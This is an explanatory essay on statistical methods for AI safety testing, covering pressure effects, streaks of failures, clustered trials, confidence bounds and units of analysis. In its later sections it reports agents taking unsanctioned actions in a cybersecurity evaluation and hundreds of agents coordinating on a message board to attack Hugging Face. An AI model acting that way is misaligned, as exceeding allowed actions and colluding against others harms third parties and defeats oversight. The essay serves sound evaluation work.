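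Rankings of many models by their pressure effects have low reliability. Suppose a tester runs 200 trials with pressure and 200 without on each of 12 models. On average, pressure raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and the models' true effects have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 points in the measured effects, so their reliability is about 0.14. A model whose measured effect is 3 points above the average has an expected true effect only about 0.4 points above it. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 takes about 1,200 trials per model in each condition, and reaching 0.8 takes about 4,700.

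Running the test twice and correlating the results, as Cramer did, would not reveal much with 12 models instead of 137 players. Ruane's method would not reveal much either at 200 trials per condition, because the true differences would widen the spread of measured effects by only about 8%, while the spread among 12 models varies by about 20% by chance. Finding no visible differences between models in such a test is therefore not evidence that they respond to pressure alike.

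Testers looking for small pressure effects have one important advantage over baseball analysts, which is that they can repeat the same situation. A batter needs decades to collect 1,900 clutch at-bats, ages in the meantime, and cannot face the same pitch both with and without the game at stake. A tester can save the state of a task and run the same version of a model from that state as often as the budget allows, changing only the pressure message. How much the fog that James described obscures a model's results therefore depends largely on how many runs the tester can pay for.

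A spread of one percentage point in pressure effects is easier to measure when failure rates are 1% and 2% than when batters succeed 26% of the time, because rare events have less variance. At those failure rates, about 300 trials per condition give a reliability of one half. But an increase of one percentage point doubles a 1% failure rate, while it raises a .260 hitter's average by only 4%. If pressure effects differ between models by only a few per cent of the base rate, as they seem to between batters, no practical test will rank the models.

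Rerunning a model also does not solve the problem of defining pressure, which baseball analysts face too. Newman warns that analysts might fail to find clutch hitting only because their definitions of pressure do not match what batters experience. A threat in a prompt may likewise have little in common with whatever makes a model fail in real use, and repeating the same threat thousands of times cannot show whether the two are similar.

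## Streaks and whether one failure makes the next more likely

Clutch hitting is about whether a tense situation changes a player's success rate. Basketball fans have a similar belief about streaks, that a player who has just made several shots in a row has a "hot hand" and is more likely to make the next one. The AI equivalent is a model that becomes more likely to fail once it has failed. Its trials would not be independent, although most of the calculations so far assume they are. For about thirty years most researchers treated the hot hand as an illusion, partly because the usual way of measuring it was biased. The same bias is proportionally much larger when the event is rare.

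### The 1985 experiment

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky started the debate with *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). They analysed shots from professional games, but opponents may guard a player more closely after a few hits, which makes those shots hard to interpret. They therefore relied mainly on an experiment with 26 men and women from Cornell University's basketball teams. Nearly every player took 100 shots from a distance at which the researchers expected them to make about half, moving to a new position after each shot.

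For each player, the researchers compared the hit rate after at least three straight hits with the hit rate after at least three straight misses. The averages were 49% after hits and 45% after misses, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.49). The researchers called belief in the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

### Three flips of a coin

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this comparison is biased against finding streaks. In their simplest example, someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of every flip that immediately follows a head. The table shows the eight equally likely sequences.

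| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 100% |
| HHT | H, T | 50% |
| HTH | T | 0% |
| HTT | T | 0% |
| THH | H | 100% |
| THT | T | 0% |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| TTT | none | undefined |

The average of the six defined shares is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin has no memory. Four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads, or half, as expected. The average is lower because heads that follow heads are concentrated in a few sequences. HHH contains two of them, but it has the same weight in the average as HTH, where the only flip that follows a head is a tail.

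The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a constant 50% chance of going in, should on average shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players shot slightly better after hits, which is considerably better than expected without a hot hand.

### One streaky shooter or many

Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's result for the bias expected at that player's hit rate and number of shots. This raised the average difference between shooting percentage after hits and after misses from 3 to 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 percentage points better than the median one. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players with usable data shot better after hits than after misses. The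 difference was statistically significant for five players individually, while chance alone would produce about one such result.

The correction also changed the result of a later study in which Olympic players took 40 shots each. They had shot about 2 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. With so few shots, the expected bias against finding a hot hand is 20 points, so the corrected difference is about 18 points in favour of one. In three other sets of controlled shooting data, the corrected average difference was between 4 and 8 points.

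Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept the bias, but after allowing for the number of players tested, they could consistently reject randomness for only one of the 26 players in the Cornell data. That player, known as Shooter 109, missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. In their view, the experiment's evidence against randomness is limited to him, and much larger experiments are needed to measure how common or strong the hot hand is.

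Ritzwoller and Romano are right that the data do not identify any other streaky player, but this is weak evidence that the others are not streaky. With 26 players, a player's result must have a P value of about 0.2% or less to remain significant after their correction. By their approximation, a player who made 60% of shots after a hit and 40% after a miss would reach that level in 100 shots only about 19% of the time.

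The average also does not seem to depend on one player. Without the player with the largest corrected difference, presumably Shooter 109, it falls from 13 points to 11, which is still more than twice the standard error. This check is rough because the standard error relies on a normal approximation and some players had only three shots after a streak of hits. But the data fit a group with several moderately streaky players at least as well as a group with one streaky player.

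### The bias when failures are rare

In AI tests the question is whether the failure rate is higher just after a failure. Suppose a tester runs many sequences of n trials, calculates the failure rate after a failure within each sequence, and averages the results. If the trials are independent and fail at a constant rate p, Miller and Sanjurjo's formula gives the expected average:

E = [p − (1 − (1 − p)^n)/n] / [1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)] × n/(n − 1)

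The average includes only sequences with at least one failure before the last trial, because the rate is undefined for the others. For p = 50% and n = 3, the formula gives 5/12, as in the coin example.

| True failure rate | Trials per sequence | Average measured rate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 49.5% |
| 10% | 20 | 6.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.54% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.59% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.90% |
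| 0.1% | 100 | 0.051% |

When the true failure rate is 50%, 100 trials make the bias negligible. When it is 1%, the measured rate is only about six-tenths of the true one. Most of the shortfall comes from sequences with exactly one failure, which make up 58% of the usable sequences. They have no second failure to follow the first, so their measured rate is always 0%.

Comparing this figure with the failure rate after a trial that did not fail increases the bias. For independent trials, the expected difference between the two rates is −1/(n − 1), whatever the true failure rate. With 100 trials, that is about −1 percentage point, which is small next to a 50% hit rate but as large as a 1% failure rate. In the usable sequences, the failure rate averages 0.59% after a failure and 1.60% otherwise. The second figure is above 1% because the comparison leaves out sequences with no failures.

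A tester who saw those two figures might conclude that the model becomes more careful after a mistake, even though its trials are independent. If each failure instead made the next trial about 2.7 times as likely to fail, the two averages would be nearly equal, and the model would appear to have no streaks even though it did.

Adding up the counts from all sequences before dividing almost removes this bias, just as it gives exactly one half for the coin. But it introduces another bias if some sequences are harder than others. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% in half the sequences and 1.9% in the other half, and all trials are independent. Nearly all the failures come from the hard sequences, where the next trial is also more likely to fail. The combined failure rate is therefore 1.8% after a failure and 1.0% otherwise, which looks like a strong streak. Miller and Sanjurjo give the same warning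 about combining shots from players of different ability.

### Shuffling the order

A permutation test avoids both biases. The tester shuffles the order of the results many times, and the P value is the share of shuffles that are at least as streaky as the real sequence. If the failure rate is constant and the trials are independent, every order is equally likely, so the biases affect the shuffled sequences and the real one equally.

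Suppose a model fails three times in 100 trials. The failures can be arranged in 161,700 ways, and only 98 of them put all three in a row, so three consecutive failures have a P value of 0.06%. At least two failures are adjacent in 9,604 arrangements, which gives a P value of 5.9%. If the model fails only twice and the failures are adjacent, the P value is 2%. A sequence with a single failure provides no evidence about streaks, because it can't contain adjacent failures.

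With many sequences, the tester shuffles each one separately and adds up the adjacent failures across all of them. Results never move between sequences, so differences in their difficulty can't be mistaken for streaks. Ritzwoller and Romano recommend permutation tests as the default. They prove that any test with exactly the intended false positive rate, whatever the underlying success rate, must be a permutation test. For sequences of 100 shots and streaks of three, they found that an uncorrected test designed for a 5% false positive rate had an actual rate of only 2%, and also had lower power.

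A significant result shows that the failures are not randomly ordered, but it does not show why. The failure rate may rise towards the end of each sequence, which also brings failures closer together. To find out whether one failure causes the next, the tester has to control what came before.

### Why real streaks are hard to detect

Correcting the bias still leaves a small experiment with low power. According to Ritzwoller and Romano, several researchers had already found the Cornell data too limited to detect plausible streaks. These researchers include Korb and Stillwell (2003), who measured the power of tests for streaks when a player's success rate changes over time.

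Ritzwoller and Romano give an approximate formula for the total number of shots needed. It applies to players who make about half their shots, and to a one-sided test that compares the shots after a single hit with those after a single miss:

total shots = [(z_α + z_β) / (2 × share of streaky players × ε)]²

Here ε is how far a streaky player's hit rate rises above 50% after a hit and falls below it after a miss. For 80% power at the 5% level, z_α + z_β is 2.49. If every player makes 55% of shots after a hit and 45% after a miss, the test needs about 620 shots. If only a quarter of the players are streaky to that degree, it needs about 9,900. The Cornell experiment had 2,515. With 100 shots from a single streaky player, the test would detect the streakiness only about 26% of the time.

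Looking only at streaks of three uses far fewer shots. If a player's hit rate changes by 5 percentage points only after three hits or three misses in a row, the chance of detecting the change in 100 shots is about 13%.

Stone (2012), in *Measurement error and the hot hand*, identified a further difficulty. A hot hand is a change in the probability of scoring, which nobody can observe. Analysts see only hits and misses, and a single hit is weak evidence that the probability has risen. The correlation between one shot and the next is therefore much smaller than the correlation between the underlying probabilities:

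correlation between outcomes = correlation between probabilities × variance of the probability / [average × (1 − average)]

Suppose a player's chance of a hit is 40% half the time and 60% the other half, and changes slowly, so that its correlation from one shot to the next is 0.9. The variance of this chance is 0.1², or 0.01, and the variance of a shot's outcome is 0.25, so the correlation between the outcomes of consecutive shots is only 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.036. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 4,800 shots. The correlation is this small even though the player's chance of a hit changes by 20 percentage points, so measuring 0.036 doesn't show that the player's form barely changes.

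The correlation is even weaker when failures are rare. Suppose a model's failure rate moves between 0.5% and 1.5% with the same persistence. The correlation between one trial and the next is then about 0.002, and detecting it takes about 1.2 million trials. The failure rate just after a failure is 1.2%, only slightly above the 1% average, even though the model is three times as likely to fail in its bad periods as in its good ones.

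If one failure directly raises the chance of the next, the effect is easier to detect, but detecting it still takes many trials. Suppose a model normally fails 1% of the time and each failure doubles the risk on the next trial. In 1,000 sequences of 100 trials, there would be about 20 pairs of consecutive failures on average, compared with 10 if failures were independent. A one-sided test would detect this increase a little over 80% of the time. The test needs 100,000 trials because only about 1,000 of them come right after a failure.

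### Errors that stay in the context

A language model has no memory of its earlier outputs unless they are in its context, the text it receives as input. Earlier outputs normally stay in the context throughout an episode (one conversation or task in which the model takes many steps), so a mistake at step 10 can affect step 11.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in their first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

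In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, accuracy fell as the task went on. They measured accuracy at each turn by checking only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake carried into later totals cannot by itself explain the decline. If the chance of an error had been the same at every turn, a model with 99% accuracy would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error.

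The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history had no errors, which is an effect of length. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

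Larger models handled long histories better, but they did not handle errors in those histories better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue an error-filled history with more errors. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier history reduced it.

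Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains them to get the task right rather than to continue the text. Another is that their earlier reasoning is removed from the context, so they approach each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. A reasoning model that has to build on its earlier work, as most agents do, may be more susceptible. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in agents on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks, ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop.

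These experiments measured mistakes in simple tasks, not harmful behaviour. A model that sees it has already broken a rule might break it again to stay consistent, or it might stop. Self-conditioning is a reason to test for the first possibility, but the experiments did not measure how often either happens.

The method is useful to safety testers whether or not one failure makes the next more likely. They can plant a failure in the history and compare the failure rate at the next step with the rate at the same step after a clean history. Testers don't have to wait for failures to occur, so detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes 2,316 trials with each kind of history, by the earlier formula, instead of about 100,000 trials in natural order. Because the tester decides which episodes contain the planted failure, neither task difficulty nor context length can explain the difference.

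A planted failure has to look like the model's own work. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the answers of models that wrote out their reasoning, the new answers no longer matched that reasoning. They then generated reasoning that did match, and the effect remained.

### Counting steps or episodes

If one failure makes the next more likely, the average failure rate per step can greatly overstate the risk of a first failure. Suppose a model takes 50 steps in each episode, and its failure rate is 1% per step until it first fails and 10% per step after that. It fails at least once in 39% of episodes. But episodes with one failure often have several, so the average rate over all steps is 2.9%. A tester who used that rate and assumed the steps were independent would calculate that 77% of episodes contain a failure, almost twice the true share.

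Testers can avoid the mistake by treating each episode as one trial and counting it as a failure if anything in it fails. This is usually the right choice when the first failure does most of the harm, as when a model deletes a database or leaks a password. When each failure adds to the harm, as with a series of false statements to a customer, testers should also report the average number of failures per episode.

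Carry-over does not weaken a test with no failures, because no earlier failure could have affected a later step. If the steps are otherwise independent and equally risky, the zero-failure bound still applies to the failure rate per step. But the bound covers only steps with no earlier failure, so it does not limit how badly the model might behave after it fails.

Separate trials avoid this effect if each starts with a fresh context, the same version of the model and a restored environment, and if nothing the model wrote in one trial is available in the next. Clearing the conversation is not always enough, because many agents keep notes in a memory file or pass a summary to the next session, and a previous trial may leave changed files or half-finished jobs on the same computer. Agents running at the same time can also influence one another.

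Testers can check for such leaks by recording the order of the trials and applying a permutation test. They should run the trials in random order, since ten repeats of a difficult case in a row would produce a cluster of failures without any leak. When failures are rare, the test has little power and will catch only strong leaks, so inspecting the environment between trials is a better safeguard. Even without leaks, two trials of the same difficult case tend to fail together, whatever order they run in.

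## Trials that fail together

Suppose a tester runs a model 50 times on each of 20 scenarios and sees no failures. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. But suppose the model always fails on 5% of all scenarios of this kind. A random set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, so the tester could see 1,000 clean runs from a model whose failure rate is 5%. Repeating the same 20 scenarios would not reveal the problem, but running new ones probably would.

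### What a repeated run is worth

A cluster is a group of trials that share a scenario, template, prompt or environment and so tend to fail together. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. It is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. If one run of a scenario fails, the chance that a second run also fails is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.1, that chance is about 11%.

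To see how clustering affects precision, score each trial 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. One trial has a variance of p(1 − p). The number of failures in a cluster of m trials includes m of these variances. It also includes a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials, so its variance is

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent trials would have a variance of only m × p(1 − p). The part in square brackets is therefore the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the total number of trials by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally precise. For k clusters of m trials, this is

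effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.1 in the example, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 1,000 runs are as precise as 169 independent ones. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds k/ρ, which is 200 with 20 scenarios and ρ = 0.1.

| Runs per scenario | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 169 |
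| 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 200 |

Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 100,000 on the same scenarios adds about 30 to the effective sample size, while adding four new scenarios with 50 runs each would add 34.

Trials can be clustered even if the tester never repeats a prompt. Kaur points out that benchmark prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. With 25 prompts per family and a within-family correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

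### An upper bound for clustered runs

A common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula. An effective sample size of 169 gives an upper bound of about 1.8%, six times the bound if the runs were independent. Kaur calls this shortcut a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

The beta-binomial model gives each scenario its own failure rate and treats runs of the same scenario as independent once that rate is fixed. The rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, set the two parameters of the distribution to ps and (1 − p)s, where

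s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

The average failure rate is then p, and the correlation between two runs of the same scenario is ρ. For ρ = 0.1, s is 9.

If a scenario has had i clean runs and no failures, the chance that its next run fails is

p × s/(s + i)

The chance that a scenario fails on its next run falls with each clean run, because a scenario that keeps passing is probably one of the safer ones. The chance is p on the first run. If every earlier run was clean, it is half of p on the tenth and less than a sixth of p on the fiftieth.

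The probability that a scenario passes all 50 runs is the product of 1 − p × 9/(9 + i) for i from 0 to 49. The upper bound is the value of p at which the probability that all 20 scenarios pass every run is 5%, so each scenario must pass all its runs with probability 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%. The 50 fractions 9/(9 + i) sum to 17.4, so when p is small, the logarithm of the product is about −17.4p. The logarithm of 0.861 is −0.150, so the bound is about 0.150/17.4, or 0.86%.

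This bound is half the one from the shortcut, although both use the same ρ. In the beta-binomial model, 50 clean runs of one scenario count as 17.4 independent runs, compared with 50/5.9, or 8.5, under the shortcut.

The shortcut gives a higher bound because it divides the number of runs by the design effect. In this model, a scenario with any failures has 2.9 of them on average in 50 runs. But a randomly chosen failure comes from a scenario with about 5.9 on average, because scenarios with many failures account for more of the total. The design effect equals this larger figure because those scenarios also contribute most to the variance. The number of failures per scenario doesn't matter in a test with no failures, since even one would have changed the result. The right divisor is therefore 2.9, which makes the 1,000 runs equivalent to about 347 independent ones for this purpose.

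If runs of the same scenario always have the same outcome, the test consists of just 20 trials and the bound is 13.9%.

| Correlation ρ | Bound from the shortcut | Bound from the beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 0.45% | 0.37% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.86% |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

A clean test doesn't show which row applies, because it has no failures to check for clustering. Under Kaur's reporting template, testers either estimate ρ from the run or state an upper limit for it. After a clean run, they can only state an upper limit. They could base it on an earlier version of the model that did fail, by rerunning the scenarios in which it failed and counting how often it failed again.

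The bound also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose instead that most scenarios never cause a failure and the rest all cause failures at the same rate. With ρ still at 0.1, the same 1,000 clean runs give a bound of 1.6%, and further runs of the same scenarios would barely lower it. Under the beta distribution, the bound keeps falling slowly, from 0.86% to 0.41% with ten times as many runs.

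Only the 13.9% bound holds for every value of ρ and every distribution, because 50 clean runs of a scenario provide at least as much evidence as one. It still assumes that the 20 scenarios are a random sample of the scenarios that matter. A careful report would give both the 13.9% and 0.9% figures and state the extra assumptions behind the 0.9%.

When a test does contain failures, the number of scenarios also limits how well the tester can estimate the variance. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) studied texts by the same author, which are clustered like trials from the same scenario. Formula-based intervals were accurate only after adjustments to both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information the variance estimate rests on. With 20 scenarios there are 19 degrees of freedom,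 so a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

Another common method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data to see how much the result varies. To allow for clustering, it has to resample whole scenarios. It is useless after a test with no failures, because every new sample also has none and the interval is 0% to 0%.

### Correlations that researchers have measured

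Agents are fairly consistent from run to run on the same question. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks and scored each answer as right or wrong. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools such as web search, and FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

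In one FRAMES test, GPT-5 with web search answered 50 questions 64 times each and got 77.3% right. If the 3,200 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 76% to 79%. The published interval, which allows for clustering, is 69% to 86%.

Repeated judgments of one item can be even more alike. Zhang and Martinez asked seven open-weight models whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item. Among items with the same correct label, the correlation between repeated judgments was 0.50 to 0.93 on the main part of the benchmark. Ten judgments therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even for the least correlated model in the standard set-up, twenty judgments would be equivalent to only 1.89. Adjusting for how difficult the model rated each item removed at most 35% of the excess variation.

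The correlation was lower in a study of whether chatbots recommend particular people. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models 120 questions about estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers, repeating each question five times per model. Answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.258 in whether they named an individual, so the 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent answers.

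| Repeated trials | Correlation ρ | Repeats per cluster | Worth in independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs on one GAIA question | 0.30 to 0.77 | 64 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Agent runs on one FRAMES question | 0.50 to 0.74 | 64 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Ratings of one item | 0.50 to 0.93 | 10 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Answers to one question about whom to hire | 0.26 | 20 | 3.4 |

In Żatuchin's study, nine of the questions had exact translations. The models named someone in 66 of 180 answers to the English versions and in 28 of 180 answers to the translations. A test that treats the 360 answers as independent gives a P value of 0.0000073, but correcting for clustering raises it to 0.074, which is not significant at the 5% level. The difference may well be real, since it pointed the same way in all three groups of questions, but nine pairs of questions are too few to establish it.

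Measured correlations can be too high when each question is run only a few times. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs per question to 0.56 with 64. Their formula calculates the variation between questions from each question's average score. With few runs, those averages vary a good deal by chance, and the formula counts this chance variation as differences between questions.

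More importantly, none of these studies measured rare, harmful failures, for which ρ could be much lower or just as high. Suppose a model's failure rate is 0.5% in half the scenarios and 1.5% in the other half. Then ρ is only 0.0025, and running each scenario 50 times gives a design effect of 1.1. If the model instead fails half the time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average rate is still 1%, but ρ is 0.49 and the design effect is 25. A tester who borrows ρ from an accuracy benchmark doesn't know which of these cases applies.

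Under some settings, repeating a trial adds no information. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) set their models to temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. They sent each of 276 requests three times, and the three outputs were identical every time. For such repeats, ρ is 1.

All the runs in a test can also share a set-up error. Żatuchin discovered during data collection that the first 600 calls to OpenAI's model had gone through an interface without web search, and had to repeat them all. Dutta and colleagues corrected their settings and reran 46 cases with a small Llama model, which then gave 16 correct answers instead of 7. More repeats under the original settings would not have exposed either problem.

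### The wording of the pressure

A pressure test also samples from the many ways of expressing the same pressure. "Finish by noon or the client leaves" and "we are running short of time" both express time pressure, but a model may respond to them differently. If a tester uses only one wording, the test has a sample of one wording, however many scenarios and runs it includes.

Dutta and colleagues measured how much wording affects a different kind of failure. They selected factual questions that a model had answered correctly, then pressed it to accept a false answer. Two researchers each wrote six versions of the pressure message before seeing any responses. The table compares how often the model gave in to these twelve versions and to the study's standard message, with differences in percentage points of questions.

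| Model | Average difference from the standard message | Standard deviation across wordings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | −13.2 | 10.1 | −22.2 to +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.3 | 8.1 | −35.1 to −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −29.0 | 13.0 | −43.5 to −4.3 |

The Qwen model's result differed by about 30 percentage points between the weakest and strongest of the twelve wordings. The standard message was unusually effective against all three models, so a study that used only that message would have overstated how easily they were usually swayed.

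Dutta and colleagues treated each wording as one observation when they tested whether the difference was due to chance. All twelve wordings were weaker than the standard message for both the Llama and DeepSeek models. They report a P value of 0.049% for each model, which is the chance that twelve fair coin tosses all land the same way.

Some of the spread between wordings may be due to chance, since each rate is based on only 23 to 37 questions and one question changes it by about 3 or 4 points. The failures were also common. For a failure with an average rate of 1%, the absolute spread would have to be much smaller, but the relative spread could be just as large. Suppose half of all deadline messages triple a 1% failure rate and the other half have no effect. A test with one message finds either a tripling or no effect, and more runs only make the tester more confident in a misleading result.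 With five messages chosen at random, the chance that they all triple the rate or all have no effect is 6%.

Averaging over wordings is right for estimating the effect of ordinary pressure. A tester worried about deliberate attackers would care more about the worst wording, because attackers can keep trying until they find it. That tester would need new runs to confirm how bad the worst of the twelve wordings is.

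### Dividing a budget between scenarios, wordings and repeats

If wordings have the same effect in every scenario, the variance of a measured failure rate under pressure has three parts:

variance = (scenario variance / number of scenarios) + (wording variance / number of wordings) + (run variance / total runs)

Repeating a scenario reduces only the last part, which comes from variation between runs. With a fixed total number of runs, that part stays the same however the tester divides them, so spreading the runs over more scenarios and wordings improves precision. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with a total of 400 runs and scenario variance five times as large as run variance. Running 100 scenarios four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten scenarios 40 times each.

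The next table shows five ways to divide 1,000 runs. It assumes an average failure rate of 2% under pressure, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points between scenarios (a correlation of 0.1) and 1 point between wordings.

| Scenarios | Wordings | Runs per scenario | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 1.1 |
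| 200 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |

Adding only scenarios or only wordings leaves the other source of variation in place. The tester can rotate the wordings across scenarios so that each appears equally often, instead of running every wording on every scenario.

Spreading the runs across more scenarios also strengthens a clean result. With ρ at 0.1, the beta-binomial upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs falls from 0.86% with 20 scenarios to 0.36% with 200. This is lower than the 0.41% bound from a total of 10,000 clean runs on the original 20 scenarios.

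New scenarios usually cost more than repeats, because someone has to write and check them. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per scenario that gives the smallest standard error is

√[(cost of a scenario / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If writing a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is 30 when ρ is 0.1 and 10 when ρ is 0.5. If a language model can write a scenario for the cost of one run, those numbers fall to three and one. But a thousand variations that a model produces from one template may belong to a single cluster, in which case they are effectively repeated runs of one scenario.

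Running every scenario both with and without pressure removes the effect of differences in the scenarios' ordinary difficulty. Żatuchin compares models in the same way. Each model answered every question, so the comparison is made within questions, and clustering makes it more precise.

Pairing cannot remove differences in how strongly pressure affects each scenario. Suppose pressure raises the failure rate by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points across scenarios. Detecting the average increase with 80% power requires a standard error of 1/2.80, or 0.36 points. With 20 scenarios, the standard error cannot fall below 3/√20, or 0.67 points. The tester therefore needs at least 71 scenarios, even with unlimited runs of each.

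Some repeats are still worthwhile. The tester needs at least two runs of a scenario to measure ρ. Only repeats can distinguish a scenario that always makes the model fail from one that does so occasionally, which may matter to the developer who has to fix the failure. And if the system will only ever face these 20 scenarios, and the test runs each in proportion to its use, the differences between them add no uncertainty.

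### Choosing the unit

The choice of unit can matter a lot. For Claude 2, for example, Anthropic found four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five samples per prompt. Using the prompt as the unit, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause a harmful response.

The exact rate per response is unknown, but the counts give a range. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to Kaur, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts went wrong. The five samples from that prompt are not five independent pieces of evidence about the model.

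In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs in a cybersecurity evaluation. The average was 0.16 actions per run. Because one run can contain several actions, this average could exceed 1, so it is not a failure probability. The failure rate is the share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action, which is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs are independent.

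That rate combines results from different models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the runs involved seven models and that two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 all came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so they must have occurred in nine runs. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions. If the 122 runs had been divided equally, each model would have had about 17, Mythos 5 would have failed in about half of its runs, and no model's failure rate would have matched the pooled rate of 8%.

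All 122 runs also used the same challenge. They provide good evidence about how these models behave on it, but they count as only one scenario when estimating how often cybersecurity tasks in general lead to unsanctioned actions.

The right unit depends on the claim. Actions are a reasonable unit for estimating total harm, runs for the chance that one use goes wrong, and scenarios for what will happen on new tasks. Kaur's template requires testers to count failures and trials in the same unit, and also calls for the number of responses generated per prompt. Publishing the results for each scenario would be even better, because readers could then calculate the failure rate for whichever unit they need.

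### Agents that influence one another

Failures can also cluster during a test if agents communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on a shared message board to attack the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

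Treating the agents as independent trials gives a failure rate of 58%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 61%. That interval is too narrow because the 700 agents joined the same attack after exchanging messages, which makes their decisions closer to one event than to 700. The other 500 did not join, so the agents were not perfectly correlated, but nobody can estimate from a single group how much another group's behavior would have differed.

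The incident counts as one failure in one trial when estimating how often a group of connected agents mounts an attack, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval may overstate the evidence, since the attack is what prompted the investigation. Estimating a rate would also require counting comparable groups that ran without incident. These limits don't make the event less serious, since 700 agents can do more damage than one.

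Influence weakens a clean result less. If agents only spread failures that one of them starts, then 1,200 connected agents that never attack have provided 1,200 opportunities for an attack to begin. The same holds for mistakes that carry over within an episode. The argument fails if agents also restrain one another, for example by warning the rest, because a clean group would then provide little evidence of how its members would behave alone.

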